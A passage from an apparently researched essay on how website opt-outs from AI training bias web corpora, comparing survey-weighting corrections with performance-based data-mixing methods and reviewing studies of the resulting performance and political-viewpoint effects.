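More often, only some of the sites in a domain withdraw. This resembles what *Olmix* calls a revision, in which the developer recomputes the changed domain's share and keeps the other domains in the same proportions to one another. The repetition limit also restricts the domain to a smaller share. With 100 billion tokens of news and a planned run of 1 trillion, the limit allows up to 40% news. If 60% of the news text is withdrawn, it allows only 16%. Withdrawal can therefore change a performance-based mixture by reducing how much of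 a domain is available and by changing how useful the rest is, but the method has no separate step for identifying which sites left.

### Comparisons between the methods

The gain in *Olmix* is large, but the results of other comparisons from 2026 are less consistent. Zhao and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both trained 1-billion-parameter models on the Pile and compared the methods with the shares its curators had set by hand. Yuan and colleagues also tried a specialised case with only GitHub code and emails from Enron. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models*, trained smaller models and used equal shares as the baseline.

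Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSALMIX*, studied fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns from example answers. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlex*, built shared software for running existing methods under the same conditions. Their results come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, while the other figures are averages over several benchmarks.

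| Comparison | Simple baseline | DoReMi | RegMix | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 44.8% (hand-set shares) | 47.1% | 47.4% | 48.4% |
| Yuan and colleagues, general | 45.8% (hand-set shares) | 47.9% | 48.2% | 48.5% |
| Yuan and colleagues, specialised | 37.7% (hand-set shares) | 38.2% | 33.2% | 38.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | 35.4% (equal shares) | 36.5% | 35.7% | 37.9% |
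| Tang and colleagues, 400,000 examples | 30.5% (equal shares) | 30.3% | 26.8% | 33.4% |
| Liang and colleagues, 30 billion tokens | 25.5% (natural proportions) | 26.0% | not tested | none |

RegMix ranges from 2.6 points above the simple baseline to 4.6 points below it. DoReMi is steadier, but in three of the six comparisons it is within half a point of the baseline. Every paper that proposes a new method finds that its own method performs best, so the last column probably overstates how well those methods perform.

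Liang and colleagues had no mixing method of their own to promote, but guessing scores 25% on their exam, so their accuracy figures hardly distinguish the mixtures. Their measurements of how well each model predicts text are more informative, but the best method changed with the amount of training. After 6 billion tokens, DoReMi did best overall, while ODM, which adjusts the mixture during training, did slightly worse than natural proportions. After 30 billion tokens, ODM was clearly the best.

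The ranking of mixtures also depends on the benchmark. Tang and colleagues report a second average, over other tests, on which RegMix scores 26.1% and equal shares 24.7%. The version of their own method that ranks first on the first average comes last of the eight mixtures on the second.

One reason for the disagreement is that small runs may be a poor guide to large ones. RegMix assumes that the mixtures that do best on small models also do best on the full model. Yuan and colleagues found that the order of some domains reversed when they used ten times as much data. Chen, Murray and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.9 between models with 30 million and 1 billion parameters, but only 0.73 when the small models had 1 million. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, got almost identical results with proxy models of 1 million and 120 million parameters. Model size labels may partly explain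 the difference, since RegMix's public code for a "1M" model builds one with closer to 15 million parameters.

The type of regression also matters. With 24 domains, Chen, Murray and colleagues found that the formula they use predicts best once there are at least 75 runs, while the decision trees in RegMix need more than 118. But when Xu and colleagues tested Data Mixing Law, from which *Olmix* adapts its formula, it scored the same as equal shares. A method's reported gain may not carry over to another corpus, so a developer needs to test it against a simple baseline first.

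### How performance weights differ from survey weights

Let Pⱼ be domain j's share of the original population, qⱼ its share of the text that remains and pⱼ its share of the mixture chosen for performance. The weight on each remaining token in the domain is then

survey weight = Pⱼ/qⱼ

performance weight = pⱼ/qⱼ

The two weights have the same denominator, so they agree in every domain only if the best-performing mixture equals the population's shares. One weight can even raise a domain's share while the other lowers it. If news falls from 10% of the text to 5%, its survey weight is 2. If the remaining news barely improves benchmark scores, a performance method might set its share at 3%, which gives a weight of 0.6. A performance weight can also be zero, whereas an inverse-propensity weight is never below one before rescaling.

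Agreement also requires the domains to match the groups that withdraw at different rates. In the earlier news-site example, a developer who treated all the sites as one domain would give every remaining site a weight of 2.14, and misinformation would stay at 26.1% of the sites. To restore the original 13.4%, the developer would need separate weights for reputable outlets and misinformation sites. Domains are usually defined by topic or source, which does not separate these two groups.

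DSIR can come closer, because the developer chooses the target. Let π(z) be the share of documents with word counts z that remain, and π̄ the share that remains overall. If the target is a sample of the original corpus and the pool is what is left, then q(z) = p(z) × π(z)/π̄, and so

p(z)/q(z) = π̄/π(z)

This is the inverse-propensity weight multiplied by a constant. A developer with an old snapshot could therefore use DSIR as a nonresponse correction, with word counts as the auxiliary information, but it would have the same limits as any such correction. DSIR draws without replacement, so it never selects a document more than once. If the developer needs all the remaining text, DSIR selects everything and the weights have no effect.

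*Olmix* could combine the two aims through its KL term. In the published method, p₀ describes the available text, so after a withdrawal the penalty pulls the mixture towards the depleted proportions. A developer could set p₀ to the original shares instead. With a very large λ, the mixture would then approach post-stratification by domain, as far as the repetition limit allowed. With λ at zero, it would depend only on predicted performance. Chen, Murray and colleagues did not test this version.

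### Random mixtures and chosen withdrawals

Tang and colleagues' method, CausalMix, uses the language of causal inference, which makes it look closer to survey statistics than it is. They treat each small training run as an experiment. The mixture T is the treatment, the model's benchmark score Y is the outcome, and X describes the pool of examples, for instance its difficulty and writing style. They estimate

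expected score ≈ g(X) + Σ θₖ(X) × log Tₖ

where g(X) is a baseline for that kind of pool and θₖ is the return from increasing domain k's share. To estimate the returns, they first predict both the score and the mixture from X. They then relate the errors in one prediction to the errors in the other, so that a good pool does not make its mixture look good. The simplest version of the method sets each domain's share in proportion to its return and drops domains with negative returns. Returns of 3, 1 and −2 would give shares of 75%, 25% and zero.

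Reading θ as a causal effect requires ignorability:

Y(t) is independent of T, given X

Y(t) is the score a pool would produce under mixture t. The condition means that, among similar pools, those that received a mixture would score no better or worse under it than the others would. This holds by design, as in a randomized clinical trial, because Tang and colleagues drew the mixtures for their 512 runs at random, without looking at the pools or the results. They add that the causal reading would be weaker if a developer had picked later mixtures based on earlier results.

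The missing-at-random assumption has the same form as the assumption in CausalMix, with a site's decision to stay replacing the mixture and the site's content replacing the score. But sites don't withdraw at random. Some owners withdraw their sites because of what they publish, so the randomness in CausalMix cannot support the assumption that survey weights need.

More runs would not help a developer measure what the missing news would have added, because the random mixtures vary only the shares of text still in the pool. The developer can use them to measure the effect of raising the remaining news from 10% of the mixture to 20%, but measuring the effect of the withdrawn news would require a copy saved before it was withdrawn.

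### Whether performance weights ignore viewpoint

The main objection to this approach is that benchmarks leave some qualities unmeasured. The 52 tasks in *Olmix* test mathematics, code and question answering, and none measures the balance of viewpoints in what a model writes. Centrist outlets block crawlers more often than partisan ones, so this balance is among the properties that blocking is most likely to have changed.

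Suppose a developer using the *Olmix* formulas splits news into centrist and partisan domains that are equally useful for every task. The two domains then have the same coefficients, so the predicted scores depend only on the total share of news. The KL term alone decides how that share is split, and it is smallest when the domains keep their natural ratio. If centrist outlets supply 40% of the remaining news and news makes up 5% of the mixture, centrist outlets get 2% of the mixture and partisan outlets get 3%. The mixture therefore keeps whatever skew withdrawal has left in the news data. The result is the same if news is a single domain, as is more usual.

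If the two domains are not equally useful, the mixture will change the political balance as a side effect. Kim and colleagues show that selecting text for one objective can raise or lower performance on others, though they studied benchmarks rather than viewpoints. When they selected training text whose vocabulary matched three benchmarks, accuracy on seven others was about 1.7 points lower than with randomly selected text. Selecting for the seven, however, raised accuracy on the three by at least a point.

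Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to what a mixture contains. In Yuan and colleagues' general comparison, RegMix's mixture drew 87% of its tokens from ordinary web pages and 2% from Wikipedia, while the mixture from their own method drew 59% and 31%. The average scores were almost the same, at 48.2% and 48.5%. Two mixtures could therefore also differ widely in viewpoint without any visible effect on the benchmarks.

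Xie and colleagues came closest to testing the objection directly. One of their tasks was recognising extremely partisan news, and its score fell by 30% when they used text selected for the least suitable of the other tasks. Recognising partisan writing is different from having balanced views, but the result shows that a political skill can suffer when the target does not include it. None of the comparisons of mixing methods measures a model's political leaning, so the objection is plausible but untested.

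Defenders of performance-based mixing can reply that developers should add a test of viewpoint, but one extra task among 53 would count for less than 2% of a plain average. Someone would also have to decide what a good score is, and one candidate is the balance of viewpoints in the original population.

A constraint would be more reliable. If vⱼ is the share of domain j's text that comes from centrist outlets and V is the share the developer wants, the optimisation could require

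Σ pⱼvⱼ = V

This is the same kind of equation as in calibration, and because it is linear, the *Olmix* problem remains just as easy to solve. The developer could then choose the best-performing mixture among those with the right balance. But this approach needs labels for every domain, and the centrist text in the mixture would still come only from the outlets that stayed.

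## The case that the loss is too small to need correcting

A developer needs neither weights nor a new mixture if a model can learn the same things from the remaining text as from the full corpus. Those who believe it can argue that the same facts appear on many sites. Suppose a fact appears on k sites, and each site withdraws independently with a probability of 8%. The corpus loses the fact only if all k sites leave, which happens with probability 0.08^k. That is 8% for a fact on one site, 0.64% for a fact on two and 0.05% for a fact on three. Even if 60% of sites left, as among the reputable news outlets, a fact reported by ten of them would disappear only 0.6% of the time.

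The true risk is higher than this sum because real sites do not decide independently. Thousands of shops, for example, withdrew together when Shoptet changed its template. The most direct way to measure the loss is to train one model with the withdrawn text and another without it.

### Training with and without the withdrawn text

Fan and colleagues did this and called the difference in performance the data compliance gap:

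gap = score of the model trained on the full corpus − score of the model trained without the withdrawn text

Everything else about the training must be the same. The gap depends on the test, the model's size and the amount of training, so a corpus has many gaps.

The smaller corpus was FineWeb-Edu without the 8% of tokens from sites that had opted out by January 2025. The sites that lost the most documents mainly covered news, science and health, but when the researchers sorted all the documents by topic and format, the mix had barely changed. The shares of news articles and of science and technology fell a little, and the share of personal blogs rose.

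They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version of the corpus. For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, which cut the filtered corpus by a further 4%. The table gives scores on six of the ten general benchmarks, along with the score a model would get by guessing.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Full corpus | Opt-outs removed | All listed news removed too |
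|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25% | 70.0% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50% | 71.5% | 71.0% | 70.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 31.8% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25% | 27.4% | 26.0% | 25.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 20.8% | 20.2% | 20.6% |
| Winogrande (resolving ambiguous references) | 50% | 52.2% | 57.5% | 55.2% |
| Average of all ten | | 42.5% | 42.8% | 42.6% |

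The model trained without the withdrawn text scored 0.3 points higher on average across the ten benchmarks. That lead comes entirely from Winogrande, where it scored 5.3 points higher. On the other nine, the model trained on the full corpus leads by an average of 0.3 points. Neither average difference is large enough to matter, and the comparison used only one model per corpus, so some of the variation is probably chance.

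The table also shows that all three models do little better than guessing on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. This weakens the test, because a benchmark that is still too hard for the models will show no gap, whatever the corpus has lost.

### Copies and other sources

Fan and colleagues think that smaller publishers made up for the large ones that had left, and that other sites had republished much of the missing news. Their search for shared runs of fifty words gives this some support. After they removed the opted-out sites, the share of documents matching *The New York Times* fell by only a quarter. The share matching Medical Xpress, a health news site, fell by 9%, and the share matching Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, fell by 35%.

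These matches have different causes. The researchers found that many of the *Times* matches were articles republished elsewhere, some on personal blogs. Medical Xpress often republishes other people's material, so a Stanford press release about a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome survived on another health site. Most Stack Exchange matches were passages users had quoted from elsewhere, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven". Finding the poem in the corpus doesn't show whether the users' own answers are there too.

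The models trained without news also did no worse on two sets of questions where newspapers should help, one about facts that change over time and one about political claims. But the first set comes from edits to Wikipedia articles. It therefore leaves out facts that never reached Wikipedia, such as a council vote that only one local paper reported, and tests the facts most likely to remain in the training data after a newspaper withdraws.

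Copies also preserve facts better than proportions. In the earlier news example, the remaining reputable outlets may still report nearly every major event, but misinformation sites make up about twice their previous share of the total. The training data would therefore contain a different balance of accounts, even if no event were missing. The surviving facts also appear on fewer sites, which can make them harder for a model to learn.

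The loss of facts that appear on more than one site also grows faster than the withdrawal rate. If the rate in the first calculation doubled from 8% to 16%, the corpus would lose twice as many of the facts found on one site, four times as many of those found on two, and eight times as many of those found on three. The robots.txt files in the experiment are nearly two years old, and platforms such as Shoptet have since begun to refuse training by default. Removing all the listed news publishers tested the effect of more withdrawals in only one industry.

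### Where the withdrawn text helped

Fan and colleagues did find noticeable losses in two of the categories in Pinocchio, a set of factual questions. One category tests facts from tables, lists and databases, and the researchers suggest that the withdrawn scientific and medical sites contained a lot of text in these formats. The other tests whether a model can reject false claims written to deceive it, and they suspect that newspaper articles help with this.

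The medical experiment used less compute because it started with a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on another 100 billion. One version trained only on permitted text in this last stage, while the others also trained on withdrawn pages from one field.

| Withdrawn text added back | PubMedQA (medical research) | Pinocchio, health and science | Pinocchio, changing facts | Questions from Reuters articles |
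|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 44.5% | 52.8% | 65.1% |
| News | 61.2% | 44.7% | 54.1% | 64.6% |
| Medical | 63.0% | 46.9% | 53.0% | 65.1% |
| Mathematics and science | 61.6% | 45.6% | 51.9% | 65.3% |

Adding the medical pages raised the two medical scores by 1.6 and 2.4 points. Scores that the added text should not have affected moved by up to 1.1 points, so the medical gains were only slightly larger than that. In a shorter version of the experiment, with 100 billion tokens in total, the same two medical scores changed by −0.4 and +0.6. The medical loss is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is a few small differences.

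The result for news is even weaker, because the researchers added each field in its natural proportion. In a corpus of 4.5 trillion tokens, their nine medical sites held about 10 billion and their ten news sites about 1 billion. The last 100 billion tokens of training would therefore have included about 220 million from the medical sites and 22 million from the news sites. So little news could hardly have changed the scores. The model trained from scratch without any of the 1,158 publishers is much better evidence that scores on general benchmarks do not depend on news.

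Fan and colleagues also used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts in *New York Times* articles. The model trained on the full corpus answered 28.9% correctly, compared with 27.5% for the model trained without the opted-out sites. The researchers conclude that the second model had lost some specific knowledge. But random guessing would get 25% right, and with 1,000 questions the standard error of each score is about 1.4 points, as large as the difference between them. A model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens of permitted text scored 30.2%, so more training made a bigger difference than the missing articles.

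GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI, answered 89.8% of the same questions. A large model can therefore learn most of these facts, but we cannot tell whether GPT-4o learned them from the *Times* or from someone else's account. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that bigger models memorise more readily and that the gap may change with size. If so, a small model is the wrong one to test for the loss of rare facts.

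### Larger models trained on permitted text

The Apertus models are a larger test. The first generation, described in *Apertus*, has 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. The developers looked for the robots.txt files of the million largest English sources and the million largest sources in other languages. Applying these files removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages. The table compares average scores on seven tests of factual knowledge before any fine-tuning.

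| Model family | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 56.9% (8 billion parameters) | 58.9% (70 billion) |
| OLMo 2 | 51.6% (7 billion) | 62.0% (32 billion) |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2% (8 billion) | 66.7% (70 billion) |
| Qwen2.5 | 58.6% (7 billion) | 72.5% (72 billion) |

The smaller Apertus model beats two of its three rivals, so it is hard to argue that a developer needs the withdrawn text to build a good small model. The larger one comes last, gaining only two points from its extra size while the other families gain between 10 and 14. We would expect this pattern if large models learn rare facts from the withdrawn sites, but a low learning rate is a simpler explanation. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that doubling the larger model's peak learning rate improved its results, and they infer that the original setting was probably too low.

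Apertus 1.5 continues the training of both models under the same opt-out rule and adds images and audio. On a different set of factual tests, the 8-billion-parameter version averages 43.5%, close to OLMo 3 7B's 42.6%. The 70-billion version averages 47.3%, behind the 51.5% of OLMo 3 32B, which is less than half its size. Qwen3.5 scores far higher than all of them, with 60.1% for its 9-billion version and 67.7% for its 27-billion version. Its developers publish its weights but not its training data.

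These models differ in their data filters, languages and amount of training as well as in their treatment of opt-outs. The large Apertus model also received only half the additional training its developers had planned. The comparison shows that a developer can honour opt-outs and still build a competitive small model, but these differences make it impossible to tell how much of the large model's deficit, if any, comes from the missing text.

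The loss is also small partly because the developers keep text when they do not know the owner's wishes. Xu, Turki and colleagues report that excluding the sites known to object removes about 2% of MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images. Keeping only sites covered by the developers' database of robots.txt files would have removed about 96%. A law requiring permission in advance would make a developer lose much more than 8%, and Fan and colleagues' results provide little evidence about that case.

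### Political stances in training text

None of the benchmarks so far measures viewpoint, which depends on the proportions that copies do not preserve. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for a link between the politics of a corpus and the politics of the model trained on it. They chose three model families whose corpora do not overlap and sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each dataset. Two language models then labelled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

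| Dataset | Model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (pretraining) | OLMo 3 7B | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (end of pretraining) | OLMo 3 7B | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (pretraining) | Falcon2 11B | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (pretraining) | Pythia 12B | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers (fine-tuning) | OLMo 3 7B | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
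| Preferred and rejected answers (fine-tuning) | OLMo 3 7B | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. The imbalance may be larger than the table suggests, because the labelling models were more likely to miss left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones. On human-labelled news articles, the models identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones.

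The researchers next compared stances on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and environmental protection. They presented each model with 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. They used 72 versions of every statement, including paraphrases and reversals, and collected 30 answers to each version. A model that always supports a policy scores 1 and one that always opposes it scores −1. For the documents, they used a similar score:

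stance = (documents in favour − documents against) / (documents in favour + documents against)

Each model and each dataset then has eight scores. Across seven pairings of a model with its training data, the average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.88. OLMo 3 already had a correlation of 0.92 with Dolma 3 before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the similarity. The correlation was weakest for Pythia and the Pile, at 0.66, and was not statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues attribute this to Pythia's many invalid answers.

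### Why the correlation does not show causation

Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association and do not claim that changing a corpus would change the model in proportion. One reason for caution is that the four pretraining corpora have very similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96. If a model's scores have a correlation of 0.92 with its own corpus, and that corpus has a correlation of 0.96 with another, then the model's correlation with the other corpus must be at least 0.77. The model's political stances would therefore appear to come from text it may never have been trained on. Separating out the effect of a model's own corpus would require corpora with different stances.

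Each correlation is also based on only eight points, and the 95% confidence interval for Falcon2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not how far one moves when the other does. If a model's stances were all half as strong as those in its corpus, the correlation would still be perfect. To know whether a small change in the corpus matters, a developer needs the size of the effect, which the study does not estimate.

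Some causal evidence comes from later stages of training. Ceron and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers aligned models with chosen political opinions and made them slightly less left-leaning. Such deliberate training is a much stronger intervention than the loss of some news sites from a pretraining corpus, so the experiments show that a model's politics can change, but not that losing those sites changes them.

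The study also cannot measure the change that withdrawal has most likely caused, a loss of centrist news. Centrist outlets block crawlers more than partisan ones do, but Ceron and colleagues put centrist articles in the neutral class, along with recipes and product pages. If every centrist newspaper left the corpus, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents could stay the same.

A small total loss can still shift the balance of viewpoints in a corpus. Left- and right-leaning documents together make up about 6% of Dolma 3, less than the 8% that opt-outs removed from FineWeb-Edu. If a fifth of the left-leaning documents and a twentieth of the right-leaning ones were withdrawn from Dolma 3, the corpus would lose less than 1% of its documents, and its mix of topics would hardly change. But the ratio of left- to right-leaning documents would fall from 1.77 to 1.49.

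Combining the two studies would be a better test. A developer could train one model on the full corpus and one without the withdrawn text, as Fan and colleagues did, then give both the 239 policy statements. The models would have to follow instructions well enough to avoid Pythia's problem with invalid answers. If that required fine-tuning, both models would need to be fine-tuned on the same examples, since the fine-tuning data for OLMo 3 is more politically lopsided than any of the pretraining corpora.

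## What is known about the sites that left

Supporters and critics of weighting agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether a developer can learn enough about the withdrawn sites to use the remaining ones as substitutes. Developers who choose their data mixture by performance would need the same information to add a constraint on viewpoint, and those who think the loss is small would need it to check that belief.

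### What auxiliary information has to predict

Auxiliary information reduces bias only if it predicts both whether a site withdraws and what the site publishes. Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, show why for weighting classes. If the weights average one, weighting changes the estimated mean by

change = Σ (class's share of remaining sites) × (weight − 1) × (class mean − mean of all remaining sites)

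The weighting changes nothing if every class withdraws at the same rate, because all the weights are then one, or if every class publishes the same kind of text, because the last factor is then zero.

Suppose 1,000 sites are split equally between two hosting platforms, and 450 remain on the first and 250 on the second. To restore the equal split, each remaining site gets a weight of 0.78 on the first platform and 1.40 on the second. If 10% of the remaining sites on the first platform and 30% on the second do original reporting, weighting raises the estimated share from 17.1% to 20%. If 17.1% do original reporting on both platforms, weighting leaves the estimate unchanged and reduces the effective sample size from 700 to 643.

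Weighting can reduce precision, but it improves precision when the classes predict the outcome, because matching the classes' known sizes removes some of the chance variation in which sites remain.

| Classes predict withdrawal | Classes predict content | Effect on bias | Effect on variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly | Weakly | None | None |
| Strongly | Weakly | None | Increases |
| Weakly | Strongly | None | Decreases |
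| Strongly | Strongly | Decreases | Decreases |

Little and Vartivarian conclude that predicting the outcome matters more than predicting the response. Like Bailey, they warn that weighting can increase bias. In a large corpus, the effect on bias matters more than the effect on variance, because the variance is already small.

For surveys with many outcomes, Little and Vartivarian suggest using the weights only for the outcomes where weighting reduces the estimated error. A developer who trains a single model cannot weight the data for some outcomes and not others.

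### How far good variables go in surveys

In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) weighted more than 30,000 interviews with members of online panels that anyone could join, then compared the results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality federal surveys. One set of weighting variables included only age, sex, education, race and region. Another added party, ideology, voter registration and whether people identified as evangelical Christians. They tried each set of variables with raking, propensity weighting and matching, which picks the respondents who most resemble members of a reference population.

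Before weighting, the estimates were off by an average of 8.4 percentage points, and no procedure brought that average below 6. Weighting on the political variables as well as demographics removed 1.4 points more error than weighting on demographics alone. The more complex methods never improved on raking by more than 0.3 points.

The political variables helped most with questions about politics. Raking on both demographic and political variables reduced the average error for political engagement from 22.3 points to 10.6, while demographics alone reduced it by 2.9 points. The political variables made little difference to questions about families and slightly worsened the estimates on personal finance. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews did not reduce the overall average error, which was 6.3 points at both sizes after raking on both sets of variables.

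Pollard, Robbins and Griswold (2026) had more success in *A Demonstration of Propensity-Score Weighting to Adjust a Social Media Nonprobability Sample*, where they compared 822 Twitter users with 1,972 people from a probability sample. The Twitter users were younger, poorer, better educated and more liberal. Propensity weights based on demographics, technological and psychological characteristics, and political ideology reconciled the two samples on 25 of 27 political attitudes.

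The outcomes probably explain part of the difference, since ideology predicts political attitudes better than it predicts household finances. The test may also have been more lenient. If "reconciled" means no statistically significant difference remained, a gap of about four points on a yes-or-no question could pass with samples of this size.

Survey respondents who refuse to share their data are a closer parallel to sites that opt out. Pew Research Center's *How we created a representative sample of adult Twitter users* (2022) compared survey respondents who gave their Twitter handles with the full sample of Twitter users. The two groups differed somewhat, and standard weighting aligned them fairly well, even though some who refused may have been especially concerned about privacy. The researchers could check this because those who withheld their handles had still answered the survey, whereas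 a site that has always blocked crawlers provides no comparable data.

### What a developer can find out about a site

No public dataset describes every website, so a developer would have to combine several. NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check rate the reliability of news outlets. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compares such ratings and merges six sets into one score. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) uses NewsGuard's ratings and the audience scores described earlier. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collects the "about" pages on which site owners describe themselves.

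| Information | Coverage | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Archived text | Sites that an earlier crawl reached | Quality and viewpoint at the time of the crawl |
| Merged reliability score (Lin and colleagues) | 11,520 news sites | Quality |
| NewsGuard score | Over 6,000 news sites | Quality |
| Media Bias/Fact Check ratings (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | 3,668 news outlets | Quality and viewpoint |
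| Audience score | 19,014 sites | Readers' politics |
| Popularity band (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | The million most visited sites | Neither quality nor viewpoint |
| Topic category (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | The million most visited sites | Neither |
| Position in the link graph (Visokay and colleagues) | Sites in Common Crawl's link graph | Neither directly |
| Self-description (Lucy and colleagues) | 10.3 million sites with English pages | Topic, country and type of owner |
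| Hosting platform (Lawenda) | 3.4 million sites in five countries | Neither |

No government survey included all the variables Mercer and colleagues needed, so they also stacked several surveys into one dataset and used a statistical model to predict the answers to questions missing from some surveys. A developer could do the same with website ratings, but so few sites have a rating that nearly all the values would be predictions.

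### Archived text

Archived text is the richest of these sources, and developers already hold a lot of it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu pages from popular sites and found that over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that their sites had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. Developers can measure the topic, style and political stance of these sites directly from the archived text, much as a panel survey can use the earlier answers of someone who has dropped out.

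The archive covers some kinds of site better than others. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, describe the crawled web as a core of well-linked sites that appear in every crawl and a shell of sites that come and go. If the core is a share κ of all sites, and each crawl reaches a share c of the shell, then

core's share of the crawl = κ / (κ + (1 − κ) × c)

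If κ is 20% and c is 25%, for example, the core supplies half of the sites in the crawl. A shell site that stays online has a 42% chance (0.75³) of being left out of three crawls in a row even if it hasn't blocked any crawler. A developer therefore can't assume that a missing site has withdrawn, and has to check its robots.txt file. Common Crawl archives these files too, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found valid ones for an average of only 409,000 of the million most visited sites in each release. About 556,000 of the million had a robots.txt file in September 2025.

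Old text also goes out of date. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of pages containing AI-generated or AI-edited text rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. Since December 2021, it has risen by 27.1 percentage points on .com sites and 4.0 on .gov sites. A developer with copies from 2021 would find almost no AI text on either and would have to guess how much the withdrawn sites publish now. Owners who refused crawlers to protect original work may use less AI text than similar owners who still allow crawling.

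Analysing the archive may itself breach the opt-out, because the reservation in EU copyright law applies to text and data mining in general. A developer who copies a page to classify its politics may therefore need the same permission as one who trains on it. If a site refused only training, a developer is arguably still free to classify its text. Lawenda found that 93% of Czech opt-outs and 86% of Slovak ones cover only training, compared with 45% to 75% in Poland, Hungary and Germany. Developers could instead use labels that researchers published before the site withdrew, although these go out of date too.

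### Ratings of reliability and politics

Different raters largely agree about which news sites are unreliable. *Social media sharing by political elites* (2022) compares NewsGuard's ratings with a list compiled from other fact-checking sources. For the 1,677 sites in both, agreement was 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The raters may miss some of the same problems, but a developer's choice of list should not matter much for sites that appear on several.

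The larger problem is that reliability scores cover so few sites. Even if Dolma contained every site with a merged reliability score, only about one in 3,900 of its sites would have one. Those sites probably supply few of the tokens as well. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that outlets with high factual ratings supplied 0.46% of the tokens in FineWeb's 2020 release and 0.26% in its 2025 release. Giving these outlets a weight of about 1.8 would restore their earlier share but barely affect the rest of the corpus.

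Reliability is also only part of a text's value for training. *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024) lists the criteria behind NewsGuard's score out of 100. An outlet gets 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content, 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly, and 7.5 for disclosing its ownership and financing. An outlet that accurately rewrites agency copy could therefore score as well as one that does its own reporting.

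Viewpoint is harder to label. An audience score of zero means that Democrats and Republicans share a site's links equally, which could be true of a centrist newspaper or a weather service. Ceron and colleagues instead labelled outlets by their articles, counting an outlet as left-leaning if more of its articles leaned left than right, and as right-leaning otherwise. They ignored neutral articles, so an outlet with 900 neutral, 51 left-leaning and 49 right-leaning articles would count as left-leaning.

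Like the researchers' document labels, this rule cannot identify centrist outlets. They also could not apply the rule to the Pile, which does not record where its documents came from. Any other label attached to a site would fail there for the same reason.

### Popularity, links, topics and platforms

Popularity strongly predicts withdrawal, but the Tranco popularity ranking includes only 0.78% to 1.20% of the sites in each of the five countries Lawenda studied. A weighting scheme based on Tranco would treat all the other sites as equally unpopular.

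Link graphs can include sites that have always refused crawlers, because crawlers can still record other sites' links to them. Researchers have also used links to estimate the reliability of news sites, assuming that sites tend to link to similar sites. *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* does this with graphs built from Common Crawl's news archive. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) uses network information to classify news sites shared on Telegram. If a site blocks crawlers, its own links are missing from a web graph, so the estimate has to rely on links from other sites.

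Cloudflare assigns topics to websites, including those of non-customers, so that parents and schools can filter them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared its categories with keywords from 661,000 sites and found that they fit, but the check gives no error rate. Lucy and colleagues identified a country for 63.2% of the sites in their collection, compared with 10.4% when they used only country-specific addresses such as .uk. They estimated from a manual check that 91.0% of their country labels were correct. Their pages come from crawls between 2020 and the first half of 2023, before OpenAI introduced GPTBot, so the collection probably includes many sites that have since withdrawn.

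Weighting by topic labels may still correct very little of the bias. Opt-outs barely changed the mix of topics and formats in FineWeb-Edu, so weights based on those labels would all be close to one.

Hosting platform helps predict which sites opt out, but among shops it probably reveals little about what each one writes. If so, weighting on it would mostly add variance. Lawenda measured how well his models predict opt-outs with McFadden's R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than the average rate and 1 for a perfect one. A model using only country scores 0.054. Adding the platform raises the score to 0.242, and adding Cloudflare and popularity raises it to 0.272.

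### Platform defaults as instruments

A platform's default might be more useful as an instrument, because it changes whether a site's text is available without the owner making a choice. Suppose two platforms have similar customers. The first allows AI training by default, and 98% of its shops remain available, with product descriptions that average 100 words. The second refuses by default, and 40% of its shops remain, with an average of 110 words. The shops that simply follow the default must then average

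(0.98 × 100 − 0.40 × 110) / (0.98 − 0.40) = 93 words

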